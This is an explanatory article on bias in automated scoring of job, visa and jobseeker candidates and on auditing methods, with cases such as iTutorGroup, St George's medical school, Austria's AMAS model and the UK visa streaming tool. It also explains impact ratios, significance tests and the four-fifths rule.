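# Bias in the Automated Scoring of Candidates and How It Is Audited

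## How candidates are scored and what bias means

Automated scoring of candidates means using fixed rules or software to turn an application into a number, a rank or a yes-or-no decision. Employers use it to sort job applications, universities to draw up interview lists, immigration authorities to grant visas, and public employment services to decide which jobseekers get help first. A scoring system is biased if it puts people at a disadvantage because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, national origin or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. It is also biased if it does this indirectly, through a criterion that nobody can justify. An audit is an attempt to find out whether either is happening.

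### One applicant, two systems

Nadia Sarkissian, an invented applicant, is 41. She has an accounting degree from Beirut, six years of payroll work and no professional certificate, and she applies for a payroll job in Germany. Suppose the employer uses rule-based scoring, with this formula:

score = 5 × years of payroll experience (at most 8 years) + 20 for an accounting degree + 15 for a professional certificate + 10 if the degree is from a German university

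Everyone with 60 points or more gets an interview. Nadia has 30 points for experience and 20 for her degree, so her total of 50 is too low. Someone with the same record but a degree from Cologne reaches 60 and gets an interview. Anyone who can see the formula can work out why, and can also work out that Nadia would have got an interview with the certificate or two more years in payroll.

Now suppose the employer uses a large language model (LLM) instead. An LLM is a program that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. The employer's software sends it the job advertisement, Nadia's CV and a request to rate her from 1 to 10. The model computes a probability for each possible continuation, perhaps 60% for "7", 30% for "6" and 10% for "8". Depending on the settings, the software takes the most likely answer or draws one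 at random, so a second run may give Nadia a different rating.

The model has billions of numerical weights, and no single one sets how many points a German degree is worth. The model can generate reasons for its rating, but they may not describe how it computed the number. To find out whether the Beirut degree lowered Nadia's rating, an auditor has to change it to a Cologne degree, leave the rest of the CV alone and run the model again, which is the idea behind a paired test.

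LLM scoring comes in four forms. A rating, like Nadia's 7, is a number on a scale. Ratings often bunch on a few values, and a bias of half a point can change the outcome for a candidate at the cut-off but not for one far above it. A yes-or-no decision hides even more, because a model that gives an invitation a 55% probability and one that gives it 95% will usually both answer "yes".

A ranking puts several candidates in order, so Nadia's place depends on who else applied. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) study the smallest case, in which the model is given two CVs and one job description and either picks a candidate or abstains. They shuffle the order of the CVs because a model may favour whichever comes first. Many working systems do not let the model abstain, because the employer wants a top ten, so even two equal candidates must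 be put in order.

The last form is similarity between a CV and a job description. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related content get similar lists. It then treats the lists as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in a two-number example, a CV at (3, 4) and a job description at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. This calculation does not test whether the candidate can do the job. A CV that repeats the job description's wording can score higher than a stronger one that describes the same work in other words, which plausibly disadvantages people who learned their trade in another language.

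### Where scores enter, and how often

Employers can use automated scores at almost any stage of hiring. Software may rank people who have not applied yet, to decide whom a recruiter contacts. It may also screen applications, mark a skills test or rate a recorded interview. A human usually makes the final choice, but if a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500 ranked applications, the score alone has eliminated the other 480.

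The number of candidates scored by such a system is hard to establish. The best American figure on recruiting comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a report by SHRM, the professional association for human-resources (HR) staff. In its survey of December 2025, 27% of HR professionals said their organisations used AI in recruiting, and 39% said they used it somewhere in HR. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, the figure for HR as a whole was 60%. SHRM drew its respondents from its own research panel, did not weight the answers, and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. "AI in recruiting" also includes interview scheduling and placing advertisements, so at most 27% of the sample worked in organisations that used AI to score candidates.

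Much higher figures circulate, many of them from companies that sell help with CVs. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on an online poll of 1,000 HR employees. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (March 2026) covers a survey by another such company, Resume Genius, in which 35% used AI to screen or rank applications. Months later, Resume Genius (2026) reported 58% for screening. Some of that increase may be real growth, but it could just as easily come from a change in who answered the question, or in whether the percentage covers all hiring managers or only those with AI. Castleman and colleagues repeat a figure of roughly 90% of employers but qualify it with "allegedly".

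*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 American businesses answered, around one in ten of those approached. About 18% used AI at all. If that figure is even roughly right, the highest claims, that nine in ten employers use AI to score applicants, cannot be true.

Large firms use AI more, though, and employ more people, so the share in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* rises to 32% when weighted by employment. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the 18% with a survey of senior business leaders which implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms that use AI. Davis et al. (2026) discuss a similar, almost tenfold difference between two surveys and doubt both results. People who answer paid online polls as executives may not be executives, and the employee who fills in the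 Census form may not know what colleagues in other departments use.

German figures show the same gap between using AI in HR and using it to score people. In the Weizenbaum Institute's 2025 survey, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, 18% of establishments regularly used AI in HR and another 7% were piloting it. But Randstad (2025) found that among German firms that use AI in recruiting, 70% use it to write job advertisements and 55% to place them, neither of which involves scoring anyone. AI scoring is probably common among very large employers and unusual among small ones, but nobody has a trustworthy count. These surveys also cover only AI, so they leave out plain rules, such as an online form that rejects anyone without a work permit.

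### How bias gets in

The most obvious way for a scoring system to be biased is to use a protected attribute directly. In the 1980s, for example, St George's medical school in London ran a program that marked applicants down for being women or having non-European names. An LLM can do this without an explicit rule, because a date of birth or nationality on the CV is part of its input and can change its output.

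Bias can also come from past decisions. Many systems are trained to predict labels, such as "invited" or "rejected", that were given to earlier candidates. Suppose recruiters used to invite 40% of qualified men and 20% of equally qualified women. A model that accurately predicts their decisions will favour men, and its training will reward this. Amazon's engineers encountered this problem with a CV-ranking tool they had trained on past applications, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A general-purpose LLM has usually not been trained on the employer's records, but it has learned associations between names, places and occupations from its training text. Its developers have then tried to train some of these out, so an auditor has to measure the direction of any remaining bias.

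Bias is harder to see when it comes through a proxy, a factor that is not itself a protected attribute but carries information about one, as graduation year does about age. In Nadia's case, the proxy is the ten-point bonus for a German degree. Suppose 90% of applicants who grew up in Germany have one, compared with 20% of applicants who grew up elsewhere. The bonus then adds an average of 9 points to the scores of applicants raised in Germany and 2 points to everyone else's. The formula produces this seven-point difference without using origin, so excluding origin from a formula is not enough to prevent such differences.

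Nadia's case also shows why "foreign" is too imprecise a word for an audit. She took German citizenship in 2019, so her nationality, the legal bond between a person and a state, is German. Her national origin, the country she or her family came from, is Lebanon. Her ethnicity, which concerns shared descent, culture and often language, is Armenian, and people who know Armenian names can recognize it from her surname. A model whose scores depend on surnames might therefore affect her even though a screening question about citizenship would not.

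Anti-discrimination laws differ in how they treat nationality, national origin and ethnic origin. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin but not by citizenship as such. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers ethnic origin but not differences of treatment based on nationality. Britain's Equality Act of 2010 includes nationality, national origin and ethnic origin in its definition of race.

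### Measuring it

Lawyers sort these cases into two kinds. Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. With the five-point deduction for women, for example, a woman's score of 62 becomes 57 and misses a cut-off of 60. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means using a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The bonus for German degrees would be indirect discrimination if it let through 90 of 100 applicants raised in Germany and 20 of 100 raised abroad, and the employer could not show that the degree matters for the work. The employer might be able to show this, because German payroll depends on German tax and social-insurance law, which a course in Beirut is unlikely to teach. A factor with a proven link to the job can be lawful despite its effect.

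Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, 80 in each group are qualified, and the system passes 60 men and 36 women.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of a group that passes | Men 60/200 = 30%; women 36/200 = 18% |
| Gap | Difference between two selection rates | 12 percentage points in favour of men |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often | 18/30 = 0.60 for women |
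| False rejection rate | Share of a group's qualified candidates who fail | Men 24/80 = 30%; women 48/80 = 60% |
| False acceptance rate | Share of a group's unqualified candidates who pass | Men 4/120 = 3%; women 4/120 = 3% |

Impact ratios multiply across the stages of a selection process. If a group has a ratio of 0.9 at each of four stages, which would not be alarming at any single stage, its overall ratio is about 0.66.

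Error rates by group are more informative than selection rates because they compare similarly qualified candidates. In the table, a qualified woman is twice as likely to fail as a qualified man. But calculating error rates requires knowing who is qualified, and an employer never sees how rejected candidates would have done the job. Past recruiters' opinions are a poor substitute if the auditor suspects those opinions are biased.

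Castleman and colleagues avoid this problem by creating pairs of CVs in which the stronger candidate is known in advance. From 186 real job descriptions, they generate CVs that meet exactly the required qualifications, then make weaker versions by removing some of these and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. The stronger candidate has all the weaker one's qualifications and more, so any sound system must choose the stronger. Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, did so in 96% of pairs on average.

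The same design can be used to measure error rates by group. If a model misses the better candidate in 10 of 100 pairs when that candidate is a woman and in 3 of 100 when the candidate is a man, its mistakes disadvantage women. The method is limited because, among real rivals, one candidate rarely has all of the other's qualifications and more. If one has a certificate and the other has experience, the design cannot determine who is better.

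### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

People who call a scoring system fair may mean that identical applications get identical scores whoever sends them, or that different groups pass at similar rates. A system can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Nadia's formula gives equal treatment because an applicant's score stays the same if only the birthplace in the file changes. Yet if all the applicants have her experience and kind of degree, and differ only in where they studied, 90% of those raised in Germany pass, compared with 20% of those raised elsewhere. The impact ratio is 0.22.

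For the reverse case, suppose an LLM screens 100 men, 40 of them qualified, and 100 women, 50 of them qualified. It passes all 40 qualified men but scores women slightly lower, so only 40 of the qualified women pass. Both selection rates are 40% and the impact ratio is 1.0, even though ten women failed with applications that would have passed under a man's name. An auditor who only compared selection rates would clear this model and flag the points formula, while one who only swapped names on applications would do the opposite.

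Better models will not remove the conflict, because part of it is arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of its qualified members who pass, and f the share of its unqualified members who pass. The group's selection rate is then

pt + (1 − p)f

If a system has the same error rates for two groups, it passes the same share of qualified candidates (t) and the same share of unqualified candidates (f) in each. The groups' selection rates then differ by (t − f) times the difference in p, the share of each group that is qualified. With t at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a group that is 50% qualified passes at 50% and a group that is 40% qualified passes at 42%. The selection rates are equal only if the groups are equally qualified or t equals f, and a score with t equal to f is useless because it passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

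People disagree about whether the standard should be equal treatment or equal outcomes. Supporters of equal treatment argue that candidates apply as individuals and should not gain or lose by other people's results. But a candidate's file reflects past opportunities as well as ability, so treating files identically can perpetuate an old disadvantage. Comparing outcomes exposes that disadvantage but does not show the cause of a gap, which may come from an irrelevant criterion or a real difference in training. Raising the 42% pass rate to 50%, with the same score and the same applicants, would also mean passing some people from one group with scores that fail people from the other.

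## Reading the rules of a points system

Nadia's formula fits on one line, but an auditor can read a longer rule-based system in much the same way. The auditor lists every input, looks for protected attributes and proxies among them, and works out how far each one moves the score. The auditor then finds out what happens to people on either side of each cut-off, since a lower score does not always mean worse treatment. If the operator updates the rules with its own past results, the auditor also has to check whether the scores helped produce those results.

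### Two age limits

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022 over a rule with only two inputs, age and sex. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, including more than 200 qualified applicants.

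An applicant exposed the rule without seeing any code. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the software rejected a woman over 55 who gave her real birth date, and the company offered her an interview when she applied again with a more recent one. HR Dive reports that she waited only about a day and changed nothing else, so the birth date is by far the most likely explanation.

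The two limits also treat men and women differently, because a woman of 57 fails but a man of the same age passes. The EEOC nevertheless sued only under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which forbids employers to discriminate by age. Using age can be lawful in other settings; for example, some immigration systems openly award points for youth.

iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing, as Claims Journal (2023) reported, and paid $365,000 to settle. A judge approved the settlement without ruling on the allegation. Divided among more than 200 people, the money comes to less than $1,825 each. The company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but if it starts again it may not ask for a birth date before making a job offer. That removes the input but not proxies such as graduation year.

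### A program that imitated a selection panel

The program at St George's medical school is a harder case because its author built it to reproduce human judgments. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, gives its history. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wanted to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview and make the choices more consistent. Franglen analysed how staff chose applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

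A list of the program's inputs would have shown what was wrong. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities then had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Surname and birthplace are proxies, but using them to infer a protected attribute and then marking people down for it is much closer to direct discrimination than Nadia's German-degree bonus is.

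The Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

The editorial attributes the bias to the panel and argues that the program added none of its own. The high correlation makes this plausible but does not prove it. Even if the program and the panel had made the same decision on 95% of 2,000 applications, they would have disagreed on 100, which is more than the estimated 60 victims. An auditor would have to compare the program's decisions with the panel's separately for women and for minority applicants to settle the question.

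St George's looked better than its rivals from the outside. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But nobody knew how many such people had applied to either school, because the application form did not ask about racial origin, a question the commission recommended adding. Two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, reported the program to the commission in December 1986, at least four years after it had taken over the initial selection. Many staff involved in selection did not know what the program contained, though its rules had been readable all that time, and those who did know had not reported the bias.

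### Following a weight to its effect

In Austria, a lower score could have brought a jobseeker either more help or less. The country's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model called AMAS to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work and to advise its staff on whom to support. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstruct its design from official documents. It sorted people into three groups:

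| Group | Estimated chance | Planned treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Above 66% for at least three months' work within the next seven months | Less support, since they would probably find work alone |
| B | Everyone else | Most support, including expensive training |
| C | Below 25% for at least six months' work within the next two years | Less support from the AMS, with supervision by an outside organisation |

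AMAS openly used several protected attributes as inputs, including sex, age group and health impairment. It also used citizenship, grouped as Austrian, other EU or non-EU. It counted care obligations, but only for women. The remaining inputs were education, occupation, employment history and the state of the regional labour market.

The regional input could act as a proxy for ethnicity where minorities are concentrated in particular districts. The AMS said that it did not use ethnic descent, and no variable has that name. But it had separate models for people with a "migration background" and did not publish how it defined the term. Allhutter and colleagues point out that migration background and ethnic descent very probably overlap. An auditor therefore has to check who each formula applies to as well as what it contains.

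The example model that the AMS published has a weight of −0.14 for women. This does not mean 0.14 percentage points. AMAS was a logistic regression, which adds up a person's weights to get a sum *s* and then turns this into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A man whose chance comes out just above 66% has an *s* of about 0.66. A woman with the same record has an *s* of about 0.52, and the formula gives her a chance of about 63%, so he goes into group A and she goes into group B. The same weight matters less for people with very good prospects. If the formula gives a man a 90% chance, it gives a woman with the same record almost 89%, and both are safely in group A.

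So the weight that caused a public outcry would have got this woman more help than the man. At the lower cut-off, the effect would be the reverse. The −0.14 comes from the short-term model, and AMAS used a separate long-term model to decide who belonged in group C. But if the long-term model had a similar weight, a woman with the same record as a man just above 25% would score about 22.5% and drop into group C, while he would stay in group B.

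It is less clear how much she would lose. Allhutter and colleagues write that the AMS planned to hand group C over to a cheaper outside service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, which draws on court documents, reports that people in group C would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures and lost only expensive specialised training. Even on that account, the woman could miss a course that the man might get.

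A single published model is also a small part of the system. AMAS had 96 models, one for each combination of two forecasts, four populations of jobseekers and twelve points in a spell of unemployment at which it recalculated the score. A characteristic with a negative weight in one model can have a positive weight in another.

### The "harsh reality" defence

The AMS argued that the weights for women and other disadvantaged groups reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If employers treat a group worse, its members have a lower chance of finding work, and a model that left this out would make less accurate forecasts. The head of the AMS defended the rule on care obligations in the same way, saying that these obligations had very little effect on men's chances.

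This argument is strong near the upper cut-off. If a woman's real chance is 63% but a model that leaves out sex estimates it at 67%, she is placed in group A and gets less help than she needs, so removing the protected attribute would harm someone the law is meant to protect.

The argument is much weaker near the lower cut-off, where an accurate forecast becomes a reason to withhold help. The AMS responded that, in its experience, expensive programmes did not significantly improve the prospects of people in groups A and C, so the money would do more good in group B.

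That claim is central, but the AMAS score cannot show whether it is true. The score estimates how likely someone is to find work, while a fair and efficient agency needs to know how much a course would raise that likelihood. Suppose a course would raise one jobseeker's chances from 20% to 35% and another's from 50% to 55%. The first would gain 15 percentage points and the second only 5, yet AMAS would put the first in group C and the second in group B. Austria's Ombudsman Board raised a related problem. If the forecasts of poor prospects kept coming true, the support that the AMS had given these people had evidently not improved their chances, perhaps because nothing would help them, but perhaps because it was the wrong support.

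Allhutter and colleagues also question how well the model captured reality. Employers in some sectors prefer women, but every woman scored under the same model got the same deduction. AMAS recorded occupations only as "production" or "service" and health only as a yes or no. The law allowed the AMS to collect data on how employers recruit, but the model used none, so the calculation treated discrimination by employers as a characteristic of the jobseeker.

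Another objection is that the model could have helped make its own forecasts come true. If women were placed in group C more often and got less training, fewer of them would find work. The AMS would then put these results into the next version of the model, and the deduction for women would grow. Staff could have weakened this effect by overruling the score, and a policy of equal funding for men and women might also have weakened it. The AMS initially cited such policies in its defence, but Allhutter and colleagues report that the equal funding policy had since ended.

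"Harsh reality" is therefore a reasonable defence of including sex in a forecast, but giving people less help because their forecast is poor requires evidence that the help would be wasted on them.

### Testing the model on young jobseekers

A model's weights do not show how often it is wrong. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the AMAS model for young adults from published figures and applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as jobseekers in Vienna in 2014. They knew from official records who had later found work. They set aside 30% of the sample, about 200 people, for testing.

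The rebuilt model misclassified 33% of the test group. Only about a third of these young people found three months' work within seven months, so predicting that none of them would find it would have been wrong about as often.

The findings on sex are the opposite of what the −0.14 weight in the earlier controversy would suggest. In the young-adult model, the weight for women is +0.20, which raises their estimated chance and makes them more likely to be placed in group A, which gets less support. Women in the test group did find work more often than men, by 9 percentage points, but the model exaggerated the difference and placed women in group A more often by 19 points. Among people who did not find work, and so could have used help, it also wrongly placed women in group A more often than men, by 19 points.

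The reported rates imply that the model put only about 20 of the 200 people into group A, nearly all of them women, and was wrong about half of them. The difference in errors between the sexes therefore comes from roughly ten cases.

The calculation may also use the wrong logarithms. Achterhold and colleagues list the weights as base-10 logarithms of odds ratios, which are the factors by which each characteristic multiplies the odds of finding work. The logistic formula above needs natural logarithms, which are 2.3 times as large. Suppose a man's listed weights add up to 0.54 and those of an otherwise identical woman add up to 0.74. Without conversion, he gets 63% and she gets 68%, so only she is in group A. With natural logarithms, they get 78% and 85%, so both are in group A. If the study used the listed values unconverted, it put too few people in group A and may have misjudged the difference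 between the sexes.

Such a mistake would not affect its finding that the model predicts poorly, because the conversion does not change the order in which the model ranks people. Given one person who found work and one who did not, the model ranked them correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Achterhold and colleagues also trained a new model on the Viennese data and tried several ways of reducing the differences between the sexes. In one, they changed selected decisions based on sex to make error rates more equal. In another, they gave some people, such as women who had not found work, more weight in training. They also trained a model under a constraint that limits the link between sex and score.

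| Model in Achterhold and colleagues | Accuracy | Jobseekers without work wrongly put in group A | Women's excess in group A | Women's excess in wrongful placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS as rebuilt | 67% | 7% | 19 points | 19 points |
| AMAS with adjusted decisions | 64% | 11% | 2 points | 4 points |
| New model | 69% | 13% | 30 points | 23 points |
| New model, reweighted training data | 66% | 11% | 10 points | 9 points |
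| New model, constraint in training | 66% | 13% | 12 points | 0 points |
| New model with adjusted decisions | 65% | 17% | 3 points | 3 points |

Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most of the corrections made the model fairer with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by only a few points, but the second row of the table shows that adjusting the AMAS decisions raised the overall share of wrongful placements from 7% to 11%. The rounded figures imply that the rate for women fell from about 19% to about 14% while the rate for men rose from almost nothing to about 10%, so much of the new equality came from wrongly placing more men.

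It is also unclear how much these errors would have affected this age group in practice. The study assumes that people in group A get no support measures, but according to Allhutter and colleagues, the AMS had promised that people under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. If it had kept that promise, the errors would have done young jobseekers little harm. Neither work includes a comparable test for older people, although the deduction for women and the risk of being placed in group C applied to them.

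### The litigation over AMAS

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021 onwards, before its use became compulsory. According to the country's supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the authority objected mainly that no law clearly authorised this use of personal data and that AMAS was a form of automated decision-making. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing.

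The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, reasoning that AMS advisers made the final decision. Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment. It accepted that employment-service law gave the AMS a sufficient legal basis, but found that AMAS might still breach Article 22. Two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a later decision depends heavily on it. Leaving the final decision to an adviser was therefore no longer enough to satisfy Article 22, and the lower court had to reconsider the case.

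On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that the court gave weight to how the advisers worked. They interviewed each jobseeker before assessing them, were allowed to correct the score, and knew that the software could not overwrite a correction. The AMS also monitored whether advisers were routinely accepting scores. The authority had warned that people tend to follow a computer's recommendation, but the court saw no sign that these advisers would treat the score as decisive.

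The victory came too late to save AMAS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all its data and development work in 2020 and lost almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the AMS would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as support for "continued use" of the tool, which is misleading because the tool no longer exists. It also notes that the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

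This dispute was about data protection, so the AMS's success does not settle whether the deduction for women was lawful under equality law. A system can leave enough room for human judgment to satisfy Article 22 and still contain a discriminatory weight.

### Feedback and the UK visa tool

The feedback loop that critics feared in Austria remained a prediction because AMAS never went into compulsory use. In Britain, campaigners alleged that such a loop was already operating. From 2015 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk, according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. The BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* reported that the tool rated each application green, amber or red and used nationality as one of its inputs.

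The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) and Foxglove brought a legal challenge. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* claims that the ministry kept a secret list of suspect nationalities whose applications automatically got a red rating. JCWI said that officials examined these applications more sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them. Both groups considered this racial discrimination under the Equality Act. They also alleged that the ministry used refusal rates to decide which nationalities to list, so that each refusal made further refusals more likely.

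The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020, before a court could hear the case. It said it did not accept the allegations, described the change as part of a review already under way, and declined to say more while the litigation continued. Foxglove called this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, and JCWI said the ministry had effectively conceded. But no judge ruled on the claim, and the Home Office admitted no discrimination. The tool's use of nationality is well established, but the claims about the secret list and the loop come from the campaigners.

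If the loop worked as they described, it did not need prejudiced officials. Suppose 20% of applications from each of two countries have a serious flaw. Ordinary checks find half of these flaws, and intensive checks find all of them. Under ordinary checks, officials refuse 10% of applicants from either country. One year, by chance, the refusal rate for the first country is 12%, and a rule gives a red rating to any country above 11%. Officials now check its applications intensively and refuse 20% of them, compared with 10% for the other country. The first country seems twice as risky and keeps its red rating, although its applicants are no different.

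An auditor who only compared the ratings with later refusals would conclude that the tool predicted risk well. A better test is to take a random sample of applications from both countries, hide the ratings, and have officials check all of them equally thoroughly. In this example, the two countries' refusal rates would then be about the same. The auditor would also need the history of the list, to see whether a country's refusal rate rose before it got a red rating or only afterwards.

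The Home Office promised a redesigned system by the autumn of 2020. The BBC reported that until then the department would sort applications by information about the individual, such as previous travel, and would not use nationality. But travel history is a possible proxy for nationality, because people whose passports give them visa-free entry to few countries tend to have travelled less. Anyone who had missed a trip to Britain because of a red rating would also have had one less trip on their record.

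## Comparing selection rates in real outcomes

An LLM has no table of scoring weights for an auditor to read, and a vendor may refuse to disclose its software's scoring rules. The auditor can still examine records of what happened to the candidates, which can reveal a disparity that nobody would have predicted from the inputs.

### From records to ratios

The auditor first has to decide which step counts as selection. Suppose software scores 2,000 applications, a recruiter opens the 200 with the highest scores, and the company hires 20 people. An audit of the software should count the top 200 as selected, because who gets hired also depends on the recruiter's choices.

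The pool should contain everyone the software scored, including people who later withdrew. If an earlier question about work permits removed some applicants, that question needs its own comparison. Someone who applied for six jobs has six rows in the data, and counting those rows as six people makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The auditor then adds each candidate's sex, ethnicity or other protected attribute, usually from an optional form that the employer keeps apart from the application, and calculates selection rates and impact ratios. These must be calculated separately for each job, because company-wide totals can hide a disparity within jobs or suggest one that doesn't exist. Suppose a tool passes 60% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% of applicants for office jobs, whatever their sex. If 150 men and 50 women apply to the warehouse, and 50 men and 150 women to the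 office, then 100 of 200 men pass but only 60 of 200 women. The company-wide impact ratio for women is 0.60, even though men and women pass at the same rate in each job.

Now suppose that 150 women and 50 men apply to the warehouse, and 50 women and 150 men to the office. The tool still passes 60% of men for the warehouse and 20% for the office, but it passes only 36% and 12% of women. In total, 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women pass, so the company-wide ratio is 1.0, even though the ratio for women is 0.60 in both jobs.

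Comparing candidates by sex and race separately can hide a disparity in the same way. If a tool passes 40% of white women and Black men but 20% of white men and Black women, and the four groups are equally large, it passes 30% of each sex and 30% of each race. Only a table of all four groups shows that some candidates pass at half the rate of others. But dividing candidates this way creates smaller groups and more comparisons, so some disparities will appear by chance alone.

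### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for an impact ratio, 0.8, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four American federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", a disparity that the employer then has to justify.

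The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores the number of candidates. A significance test takes that number into account. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ with selection rates p₁ and p₂, and a rate of p for everyone together, the usual statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same prospects. In that situation, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in about 5% of audits. American courts have often looked for a gap of two or three standard errors. Three invented employers show how the test and the rule can disagree:

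| Employer | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio for women | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| Small firm | 30 of 100 (30%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Retailer | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 1,350 of 5,000 (27%) | 0.90 | 3.3 |

The insurer has a problem on either measure. The gap in its selection rates is 8 percentage points in favour of men, with a standard error of about 3 points.

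The small firm has the same ratio, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 30% of audits, and four more successful women would have closed it. The firm's data are compatible with a gap anywhere from about 23 points in favour of men to about 7 points in favour of women, so 150 applications are too few to tell whether it favours either sex.

The retailer comfortably satisfies the four-fifths rule. But a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits, and 150 more women would have passed if their pass rate had matched the men's. Under the guidelines, a difference that satisfies the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and one that violates the rule may not count if it is based on small numbers.

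A significance test has the opposite weakness to the four-fifths rule, because with enough candidates almost any gap is statistically significant. With 100,000 men and 100,000 women, selection rates of 30% and 29.5% give a z of 2.4, which is significant at the 5% level, even though the impact ratio is 0.98. An auditor therefore needs to report the ratio, the gap, the test result and the number of candidates. An auditor who tests 100 combinations of job and group at that level should expect about five significant results from chance alone, and so needs a stricter threshold or a second set of data.

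The impact ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass an easy first step, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though women are four times as likely to fail.

The rule may soon lose its official backing. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from June, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability for unequal results. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding them was discrimination.

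That danger is real for an employer that treats 0.8 as a target and adjusts its results until they reach it. But an employer with a low ratio can still defend the practice under Title VII by showing that it is related to the job. The opinion requires proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, which is harder to provide with selection rates alone, as the warehouse example shows.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, but the EEOC plans to rescind its version of the guidelines. According to another National Law Review article, the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, effective in January 2027, and the change would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that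 the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no news of a final rule had appeared by early December.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires some employers to have impact ratios calculated, regardless of what happens to the federal guidelines. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required any "automated employment decision tool" in use to have had an independent audit within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

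*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the legal definition, which covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that considers the score one of several equal factors can decide that the law does not apply.

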